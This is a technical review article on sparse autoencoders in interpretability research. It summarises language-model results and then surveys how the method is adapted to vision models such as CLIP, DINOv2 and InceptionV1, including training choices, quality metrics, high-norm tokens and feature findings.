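# Sparse autoencoders in vision and 3D generative models: what they have found and how the results differ from language models

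## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what has it shown in language models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use it to find out what the larger network represents. The larger network processes its input layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of input, such as a word fragment (a token) or a small square of an image (a patch). An activation often holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing recognisable on their own. The SAE turns the activation into a longer list of features, one for each learned direction, and almost all of them are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name.

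The idea behind sparse autoencoders came from work on images. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that learning a sparse code for patches of natural photographs produces small, oriented edge detectors, much like the cells that physiologists had found in the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers applied the idea to language models in 2023 and have since applied it to vision models. Four kinds of network matter in the vision work. An image encoder, such as Meta's DINOv2 or the vision half of OpenAI's CLIP, turns an image into vectors for use in other tasks. A vision-language model takes in images and text and usually answers in text. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over a series of steps. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an input to a small, noisy code and reconstructs the input from it.

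### Neurons, superposition and directions

The obvious unit to study is the neuron, which is one position in the activation vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic unit responds to only one recognisable concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

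One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions, causing some interference between them. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Overlapping features seldom interfere if they seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and found that superposition arose during ordinary training, provided that the useful features were sparse in the data.

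Superposition in this sense presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode human-understandable concepts as directions in activation space. Much evidence supports the existence of such directions, beginning with the "vector arithmetic" of word embeddings, but it does not show that every concept is encoded this way.

Bricken and colleagues tried training networks without superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. A toy example shows why. Suppose that four kinds of context are equally common, each with its own correct next token, and that the network has a single neuron, either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network gets that kind right and guesses among three tokens for the rest, with an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens,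 and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favors the neuron that responds to two kinds. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the network as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes a strength for each feature from the activation $x$, and a decoder, which adds up the corresponding directions to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

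$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is usually many times longer than $x$. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature on this input. All the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

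$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The quantity of real interest is the number of active features (its average over many activations is the L0), but a count gives the training procedure no slope to follow, so the sum of strengths stands in for it. Designers must also control the length of the directions. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every strength, lengthen every direction to match, and so escape the penalty.

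For example, suppose an activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and the dictionary has four directions of length one, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, with all offsets at zero. An encoder that measures how far $x$ points along each direction returns 3, 4, 5 and 0. Decoding with all of these values gives $(6, 8)$, which is twice $x$, because the directions overlap. Two sparser codes reconstruct $x$ exactly: $3d_1 + 4d_2$, with two active features, and $5d_3$, with one. With $\lambda = 1$, the first has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so the penalty favours the single feature. The penalty also shrinks that feature's strength. Reducing the strength from 5 to 4.5 changes the reconstruction to $(2.7, 3.6)$, which adds a squared error of 0.25 but lowers the total loss to 4.75.

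ReLU SAEs shrink their features in this way. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, an encoder that keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps the 5 in the example, and the SAE reconstructs $x$ exactly. TopK also lets researchers choose the L0 directly, whereas with ReLU they must try different values of $\lambda$ until they get the L0 they want.

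TopK's drawback is that it uses the same number of features for every activation, however much or little the activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to the whole batch, keeping the $n \times k$ largest feature strengths across $n$ activations. Some activations then use one feature and others more than 80. After training, when there may be no batch, the SAE sets to zero every strength below a fixed threshold, which is estimated from the smallest strengths that the batch selection kept. Other variants include JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, and the matching-pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones left over.

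These choices affect both how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how well it preserves the model's predictions. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same L0 on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at two of the three sparsity levels. An SAE with lower reconstruction error therefore does not always preserve more of the information the network uses.

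Researchers can also edit features. They ablate a feature by removing its contribution from an activation to see what changes in the output, and steer with it by adding or strengthening it to change the output in an intended way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, writes the edit, in the notation above, as $x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$, where $z'$ is the edited list of strengths. This form isolates the effect of the edit because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If researchers feed only the reconstruction back into the network, they mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction error.

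### The results that made the method known

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches it. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model predicted Arabic text less well, and when they held features at a high value, the model generated text that fitted their interpretations. SAE training does not use the model's output, so these effects on the output are separate evidence that the network uses the features.

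The team had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to check. For a broader sample, one member scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Activations reflect the data as well as the network, so an SAE could in principle recover patterns that belong to the text alone. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the resulting activations. Many features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text by itself would produce, although this rests on their own interpretation of the features. The number of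 features for a concept also depends partly on the size of the SAE's dictionary, an effect called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), compared with three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code. Many features respond to the same concept in several languages, and some also respond to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. In the largest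 SAE, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the share of idle features to 7%. To measure what the SAE leaves out, they replaced GPT-4's real activation with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Scoring features automatically

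Millions of features are too many to inspect by hand, so SAE researchers adopted an automated test that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed for neurons in 2023. A language model reads passages on which the feature fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of other passages. The autointerpretability score (AIS) is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no relation.

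In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the test to Pythia, a family of small open models. Scores varied widely among the first five features in one dictionary. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. On average, SAE features scored well above neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output,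 which the test does not measure.

A description's score depends heavily on the passages used to test it. If these are only random text and passages that activate the unit strongly, a description can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" still received a high score. Bricken and colleagues used a harder test, drawing half of their examples from across the whole range of activation strengths. Scores are therefore not directly comparable when the passages were sampled differently.

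### Doubts since 2025

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a task that is useful in its own right, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. The team expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar prompts better because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

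The linear probe generalized better instead. Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, and the probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features could not fit even the training data. Sets of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts when applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The features did help the team find a flaw in its data, which was that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team still gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

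Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a sparse classifier generalise better, so the experiment does not test whether the features are crisp or complete. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, and that other attempts at useful tasks had also failed. Marks's objection weakens conclusions about what SAE features represent, but not the practical finding that a method needing less compute performed better.

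In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result across many datasets. SAE classifiers sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of those methods brought no consistent gain. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering a model towards a chosen output language, in which using the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

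Lamsiyah and colleagues also separate four easily confused claims: that an SAE recovers the true underlying structure, that a feature's description predicts its behaviour, that the network itself uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. Success on one does not establish another. The first is the hardest to check in a real network. In an artificial setting with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Even Smith and colleagues allowed for some exceptions on usefulness, and one of the few they named was outside language, where SAEs had shown promise for making diffusion models unlearn concepts.

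## What has to change to fit one to an image model?

An SAE takes in a vector and returns a vector, so its equations stay the same for an image model, but the procedure around it changes. Researchers must choose which of the model's vectors to collect and how many per image. They also need a new test of whether a reconstruction is good enough, because an image encoder does not predict a next token.

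### Patches, class tokens and grid positions

Most of the encoders in this work are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from different patches. CLIP and DINOv2 add one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts out the same for every image, gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and is used to produce CLIP's final output. An SAE trained on class tokens has features that describe the image as a whole. Training on patch vectors instead gives features with a location in the image, though these SAEs have tended to score lower on interpretability.

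Older convolutional networks, such as Inception v1, have no patches. Each layer produces a grid of vectors, and the SAE treats each one as it would a patch vector. A vector in an early convolutional layer depends only on a small area around its position, whereas a patch vector can hold information from the far side of the image after a single layer. Choosing which vectors to use is more complicated still in generators, because a diffusion model computes new vectors at every denoising step, and a model that works on the compressed code of a VAE has vectors for parts of the code instead of parts of a picture.

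A 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors. An L0 of 50 per patch means 9,800 feature activations for the image, compared with 50 for an SAE on the class token with the same L0. The number of distinct features is smaller than 9,800 because neighbouring patches often share features. If 60 patches show the same blue sky, a sky feature may fire on all 60, but it still counts as one distinct feature.

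*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports L0 both per vector and per image. Its version of CLIP uses 32-pixel patches, so an image has 49 patch vectors and one class token. One of the SAEs had an L0 of 57.31 per vector and 2,862.89 per image. An L0 from a vision paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per vector or per image.

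### Which layer, and which images

Researchers who want abstract features usually take activations from a late layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used patch vectors from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP and DINOv2. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used class tokens from four layers of a larger CLIP model, ranging from layer 11 to layer 23, and the model's final output.

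The best layer for training an SAE may differ between the class token and the patch tokens. At a fixed sparsity penalty, Joseph and colleagues found that the class token activated about 3 features in CLIP's first layer and 31 in its sixth. Early in the network, the class token has had few layers in which to take in information from the patches, so an SAE trained on it has little to learn.

Researchers train nearly all of these SAEs on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and is small and narrow by the standards of language work. Bricken and colleagues had about two million activations per feature in the SAE they studied most closely. An SAE with 49,152 features that goes through ImageNet once, reading only class tokens, has about 24 per feature. Researchers can repeat the images, but this adds no new content. The training schedule in *Sparse Autoencoders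 Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* amounts to over 300 passes through the class tokens.

Patches supply far more vectors. At 196 per image, ImageNet yields about 235 million, and Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on a random sample of 100 million. Because neighbouring patches are so alike, an SAE learns less from 196 vectors from one image than from 196 vectors from different images. Using only a few vectors per image takes less compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* trains the SAEs it uses for steering on two random tokens per image.

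Training an SAE on a task's own images instead of ImageNet made little difference in two tests by Joseph and colleagues. In both, CLIP relies on a misleading cue, which is hair colour when it classifies gender in photographs of celebrities and the background when it classifies types of bird. They ablated the SAE features for the cue and measured accuracy on the group of images that CLIP classified worst. With TopK SAEs at $k = 64$, ablation at the best layer raised accuracy on the faces from 77.8% to 84.4% with the ImageNet SAE and to 86.1% with the SAE trained on faces. On the birds, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.8% with the ImageNet SAE and to 30.2% with the SAE trained on the bird images. However, ImageNet covers the subjects of both tasks to some extent.

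### Checking quality without next-token prediction

CLIP allows a close substitute for the next-token test used on GPT-4, because it has a text encoder that gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector with those of sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat", one for each class. The similarities can be turned into probabilities, which give a loss that is low when the correct class is likely. Researchers compute this loss with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstructions and with zeros in their place, and report the share of the loss recovered:

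$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

For one SAE in CLIP's first layer, Joseph and colleagues report a model loss of 4.339 when the layer's activations are set to zero, 3.501 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, and 3.412 when they are left unchanged. The SAE therefore recovers 0.838 of the 0.927 that zeroing adds to the loss, or about 90%. For an SAE in the second layer, the three losses are 16.305, 4.521 and 3.414, so it recovers about 91%. Despite its slightly higher percentage, the second SAE adds 1.107 to the model's loss, compared with 0.089 for the first. Its percentage is high only because zeroing the second layer raises the loss so much.

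The test can also be too coarse. Joseph and colleagues' TopK SAEs for all tokens explain between 68% and 83% of the variance, depending on the layer, yet recover 100% of the loss in every layer. The missing variance may have no bearing on ImageNet classes, or the test may be failing to detect its effect. The original model's loss in this test is 6.762, close to the 6.908 that a model would score by giving all 1,000 classes equal probability, although CLIP is a much better classifier than that. CLIP normally multiplies its similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. A loss so close to guessing suggests that the calculation left out this constant, which would shrink every difference the test is supposed to show. In the last layer, the test also cannot detect errors in the patch vectors, because they can no longer affect the class token.

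Other checks avoid some of these weaknesses. CLIP's training objective, the contrastive loss, measures how well the model matches a batch of images to their captions, so it covers more than a fixed list of classes. Researchers can also compare the model's output vectors with and without the SAE. This comparison needs no labels and works for DINOv2, which has no text encoder. In the two examples above, the cosine similarity between the two outputs (1 means they point the same way) was 0.978 for the first layer and 0.897 for the second, a difference that does not show up in the percentages.

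Stevens and colleagues also trained simple task models on top of the frozen encoders, which they used to test edits to features. One identifies 200 bird species from CLIP's class token with 79.9% accuracy. Another labels every patch of a scene from DINOv2's patch vectors, which suits a patch-level SAE because each patch has its own label. They chose the SAE's sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at the resulting features. This is sensible if the aim is readable features, but it makes their settings hard to compare with ones chosen by a numerical score.

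### Prisma and the high L0 of vision SAEs

*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for studying vision and video transformers, has the main public collection of SAEs for these encoders. It includes over 80 trained SAEs and related models, covering every layer of the base-sized CLIP and DINO (DINOv2's predecessor). CLIP has separate SAEs for class tokens, patches and both together, in ReLU and TopK versions. Each expands a 768-number activation into 49,152 features and was trained for one pass through ImageNet.

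The ReLU SAEs needed far more active features than SAEs for language models. At a comparable level of explained variance, SAEs for CLIP have an L0 of 500 or more per patch, while those for GPT-2 Small have an L0 of 12 to 74 per token. In their steering study, Joseph and colleagues report 300 to 700 per patch, which they put at 3 to 14 times the figure for GPT-2. In every layer, patches near the centre of the image use more features than those at the edge. This pattern probably comes from the data, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

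The comparison depends on how strictly the researchers enforce sparsity. In these figures from the steering study, L0 varies widely among ReLU SAEs all fitted to the output of the feed-forward part of CLIP's sixth layer.

| Sparsity penalty | Variance explained | L0 per vector | L0 of class token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 76.8% | 368 | 31 | 96.5% |
| 0.00008 | 81.0% | 507 | 40 | 97.2% |
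| 0.00005 | 88.2% | 930 | 93 | 98.6% |
| 0.00001 | 98.3% | 1,841 | 1,285 | 99.9% |

Joseph and colleagues offer four explanations for the gap but test none of them. The first is that images are denser than text. A patch may show a colour, a texture, an edge, part of an object and the lighting at once. Visual content may also lack the steep drop from common to rare items found in language.

The second possible explanation is that an image patch is a larger share of its input than a token is. CLIP divides an image into about 50 vectors, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time, roughly 20 times as many. Dividing the 500 active features per patch by 20 gives 25, which is in the normal range for language. Equivalently, a whole image has about 25,000 feature activations, and a full-length GPT-2 input has between 12,000 and 76,000. These totals are similar, but an image and a passage of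 1,024 tokens need not hold equal amounts of information. A direct test would compare versions of CLIP with different patch sizes, since smaller patches should need fewer features each if the explanation is right.

Their third explanation is that class tokens and patches do different jobs and need different levels of sparsity. In the most extreme case, an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, had an L0 of 122,631 on the class token and still worked for steering generated images. Joseph and colleagues divide this L0 by the number of patches in the image to get 479, then adjust for the length of a GPT-2 input to get 120. The adjusted number looks ordinary, but the SAE still used over 100,000 features to encode a single vector, which is hard to call sparse.

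The last explanation is that the training methods were designed for language and fit images badly. Joseph and colleagues' results give this some support. Their TopK SAE for CLIP's fifth layer explains 80% of the variance with 64 active features, while a ReLU SAE in the same layer uses 406 to explain 77%. The two were trained on activations from slightly different points in the layer, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that part of the high L0 comes from the ReLU SAE and its sparsity penalty. However, the TopK SAEs still contained polysemantic features with $k$ at 64 or 128, which led Joseph and colleagues to suspect that $k$ should be higher.

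*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* uses a later design, the Matryoshka SAE (named after Russian nesting dolls), to ease the conflict between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. A small group of features must reconstruct the activation on its own, and so must each larger group that contains it, up to the full dictionary. The early features tend to capture broad concepts and the later ones add detail.

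### When the reconstruction beats the original

In Prisma, replacing an activation with the SAE's imperfect copy sometimes made the model slightly better, even though the copying errors should hurt it. This happened in some layers for TopK SAEs on CLIP's class token, ReLU SAEs on all of CLIP's tokens, and ReLU SAEs on DINO. With the TopK SAEs, the improvement grew in later layers. Joseph and colleagues saw no significant gain from ReLU SAEs trained on class tokens alone or on patches alone.

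The gains are small. In CLIP's last layer, the TopK SAE lowered the loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578. That drop is about 3% of the gap between the original model's loss and the loss from giving every class equal probability, although the scale of this test probably understates the change.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. With only 64 features available, it keeps the strong components of the activation and drops weak ones that may hinder classification. The gain may also come from fitting the SAE to ImageNet, which contains a far narrower range of images than CLIP's training data. Such an SAE keeps the directions that matter for ImageNet and may discard others that only cause confusion when the test uses ImageNet's classes. If so, the gain should disappear on images unlike those in ImageNet. Joseph and colleagues did not test this, and they describe the mechanism as unclear.

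A lower loss on ImageNet is weak evidence that an SAE preserves the encoder's abilities. *Sparse CLIP*, which builds sparsity into CLIP's training, reports that SAEs fitted after training often reduce performance on downstream tasks and weaken the link between images and text.

### Dead features

A dead feature never fires, or almost never. Dead features waste capacity and were already a problem in the largest SAEs for language models. The Prisma SAEs use a common remedy, an extra term in the training loss that pushes dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

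Some features still died. In deeper layers, the share of live features rose in SAEs for the class token but fell in SAEs for patches. Joseph and colleagues infer that information moves from the patches to the class token as the network builds a description of the whole image. If so, one dictionary size and one value of $k$ will not suit every layer, and a patch-level SAE in a late layer may have many features with nothing to represent.

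### High-norm tokens

Vision transformers also produce a few patch vectors that are much longer than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that these high-norm tokens appear on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as those in plain background. They hold less information about what their own patch looks like than ordinary patch vectors do. One hypothesis is that the model reuses these redundant patches to store information about the whole image. The paper's remedy was to retrain the model with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, which take over this role.

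Language models also produce high-norm tokens, as *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) points out, so the cause seems to lie more in the transformer architecture than in images. The paper removes these tokens without retraining, by editing the few neurons that produce them.

SAEs are trained on squared error, so a vector ten times as long adds a hundred times as much error when the SAE gets it wrong by the same proportion. A few background patches with long vectors can therefore account for a large part of the training loss. Long vectors also raise a ReLU SAE's L0, because doubling a vector's length quadruples the error from leaving a feature out but only doubles the sparsity penalty for including it. Joseph and colleagues attribute the wide spread of L0 across CLIP's patches to high-norm tokens. Stevens and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before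 training, which avoids the imbalance.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, instead trained separate SAEs on these tokens at layer 8 of the small version of DINOv2. They trained one on the longest 2.37% of patch vectors (the high-norm tokens) and the other on the registers of a version that has them. Almost no features died, but the reconstructions were poor, with a cosine similarity to the original vectors of about 0.63. Ablating the five most active features changed the model's final patch vectors by 0.31% for the high-norm tokens and by 48.17% for the registers.

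The large number is not evidence that those five features matter, because ablating the five least active register features had nearly the same effect, 47.05%. Varma and colleagues describe replacing the original vector with the edited reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so the SAE's poor fit also degrades every register. The registers themselves seem to be important. When they replaced registers with their average values, without using an SAE, one replacement made almost no difference and a second caused a drop of about 50%.

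The small number is uncertain for another reason. In the large DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens form a clearly separate group, and *Vision Transformers Need Registers* picked them out with a fixed cut-off at a norm of 150. Varma and colleagues instead took a fixed percentage of tokens, as did *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which used the top 2% for each model. A percentage always selects some tokens, even if the model has no separate group. Earlier work had observed the artefacts mainly in the largest versions of DINOv2, so some of the tokens selected in the small one may be ordinary patches with slightly higher norms than the rest.

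## What features have been found in models that encode images?

Image encoders contain features for simple visual patterns, such as curves at a particular angle, and for abstract subjects, such as Brazil. Researchers usually identify a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. This shows that the feature correlates with a concept, but not that the encoder uses the feature. To show that, researchers must edit the feature and check whether the output changes, which few studies of encoders have done.

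### Curves and edges in InceptionV1

Before SAEs, interpretability researchers tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They probably understood its curve detectors best, each of which fires on curved edges at a particular orientation. The set that Nick Cammarata and colleagues described in 2020 had no neurons for some orientations. Many other neurons were polysemantic and hard to explain.

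Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to both problems with SAEs trained on five early layers. She showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had done, and recorded how strongly each SAE feature responded. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that those neurons missed. InceptionV1 therefore encodes curves at the missing orientations through combinations of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

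The SAEs also broke several puzzling neurons into simpler features. One neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise separated into features for brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrast and striped patterns. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

A third neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum strength fell, while that of each single-curve feature grew. If the penalty had only shrunk activations, all three features would have weakened, so the stronger penalty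 seems to have made the SAE represent curves less with the double-curve feature and more with the other two. Whether a double-curve feature appears therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings.

Artificial curves are a better test than photographs because the researcher can vary the angle and keep everything else fixed, but this evidence is still correlational. Gorton did not ablate the new curve features, so it is unclear whether later layers use them. She calls the work a very early report and offers its cases as examples rather than a systematic survey. Orientation is also continuous, so any finite set of curve features divides it somewhat arbitrarily. Thomas Fel and colleagues later examined this problem in DINOv2.

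The SAEs probably missed some features too. The layer with most of the curve detectors has several parallel branches, each with filters of a different size, and Gorton trained her SAEs on only one branch to save computing power. She later trained an SAE on the whole layer and found that many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch she had studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

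### Countries and accidents in CLIP and DINOv2

The late layers of vision transformers contain much more abstract features. Stevens and colleagues built a tool for exploring them in CLIP and DINOv2. A user selects patches in a picture, and the tool adds up each feature's activation over those patches. It then shows the ImageNet images that most activate the features with the highest totals. Selecting a blue jay's wing, for example, brings up a feature whose top images show blue feathers.

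CLIP has features for particular countries. One fires on the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another fires on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not on the Belgian flag, which resembles the German one. A feature for the United States fires on a portrait of George Washington but not on one of Louis XIV. CLIP also has a feature for accidents, which fires on photographs of crashed cars and planes and on cartoon crashes.

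Stevens and colleagues then looked for the closest matches in DINOv2. The best candidate for Brazil fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The best candidate for accidents fired on only some of the examples, and the concept seemed to be divided among features for visual details such as crumpled metal. The researchers attribute the difference to training. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and a caption can use the same word for a photograph of a crash and a drawing of one. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, so it had no captions to link the two.

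Captions plausibly explain the difference between CLIP and DINOv2, but the comparison is one-sided. Stevens and colleagues started each search with a CLIP feature and looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, so they may have missed features that only DINOv2 has. An SAE can also miss a concept that the encoder represents, so the lack of a Brazil feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that DINOv2 doesn't represent Brazil. The two encoders were also trained on different image datasets, so captions may not be the only cause. Stevens and colleagues judged the features by eye rather than with a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. For the country and accident features, they report only correlations.

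### Testing features by suppressing them

Stevens and colleagues tested how other features affect the output. They suppressed a feature in the patch vectors of layer 11, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the encoder on the result. They then passed the encoder's output to their task models, which identify birds from CLIP's vectors and label the patches of a scene (segmentation) from DINOv2's.

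| Task | Feature suppressed | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CLIP) | Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| Birds (CLIP) | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Birds (CLIP) | Black necklace marking | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Birds (CLIP) | Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| Segmentation (DINOv2) | Sand | Sand | Earth or water |
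| Segmentation (DINOv2) | Bed | Bed | Pillow or table |

In each bird example, the new label is a similar species that lacks the suppressed marking. General damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce such specific errors, so these features seem to affect the classification as expected. The segmentation examples also helped show what a feature covers. Suppressing what looked like a car feature removed a van as well as every car from the predicted scene.

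Suppressing a segmentation feature changed the labels of the matching region and left the rest of the scene largely intact, even though the edit applied to every patch. Stevens and colleagues conclude that the features are largely independent of one another. This evidence is weaker if the edit only sets the feature's strength to zero, because patches where the feature was already inactive do not change and the edit itself guarantees some of the selectivity. Their interface also allows negative strengths, which alter every patch and make the test stricter.

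All of these results are hand-picked examples. Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppression has the expected effect across many images, or what happens when they suppress a different active feature by the same amount. A similar control overturned the apparent result of the registers experiment.

### Categories in the ImageNet hierarchy

ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. For example, a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, which is a kind of dog. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used this tree to look for features that match a whole category. They trained a separate SAE with 12,288 features on the class token at each of the 40 layers of the largest DINOv2 model.

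For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. They then calculated the feature's coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes on which the feature fires}}{\text{ImageNet classes in that category}}$$

Suppose a feature fires on orcas and grey whales, and these are ImageNet's only whales. The smallest category that contains both is "whale", so the coverage is 2/2 = 1. If the feature also fired on one class of warship, the smallest category would include both animals and vehicles. That could be nearly all 1,000 classes, and the coverage would fall to about 3/1,000 = 0.003, so a single stray class can sharply lower the score of an otherwise coherent feature. A feature that fires on only one class always scores 1, so Olson and colleagues also measured how high in the tree each category is.

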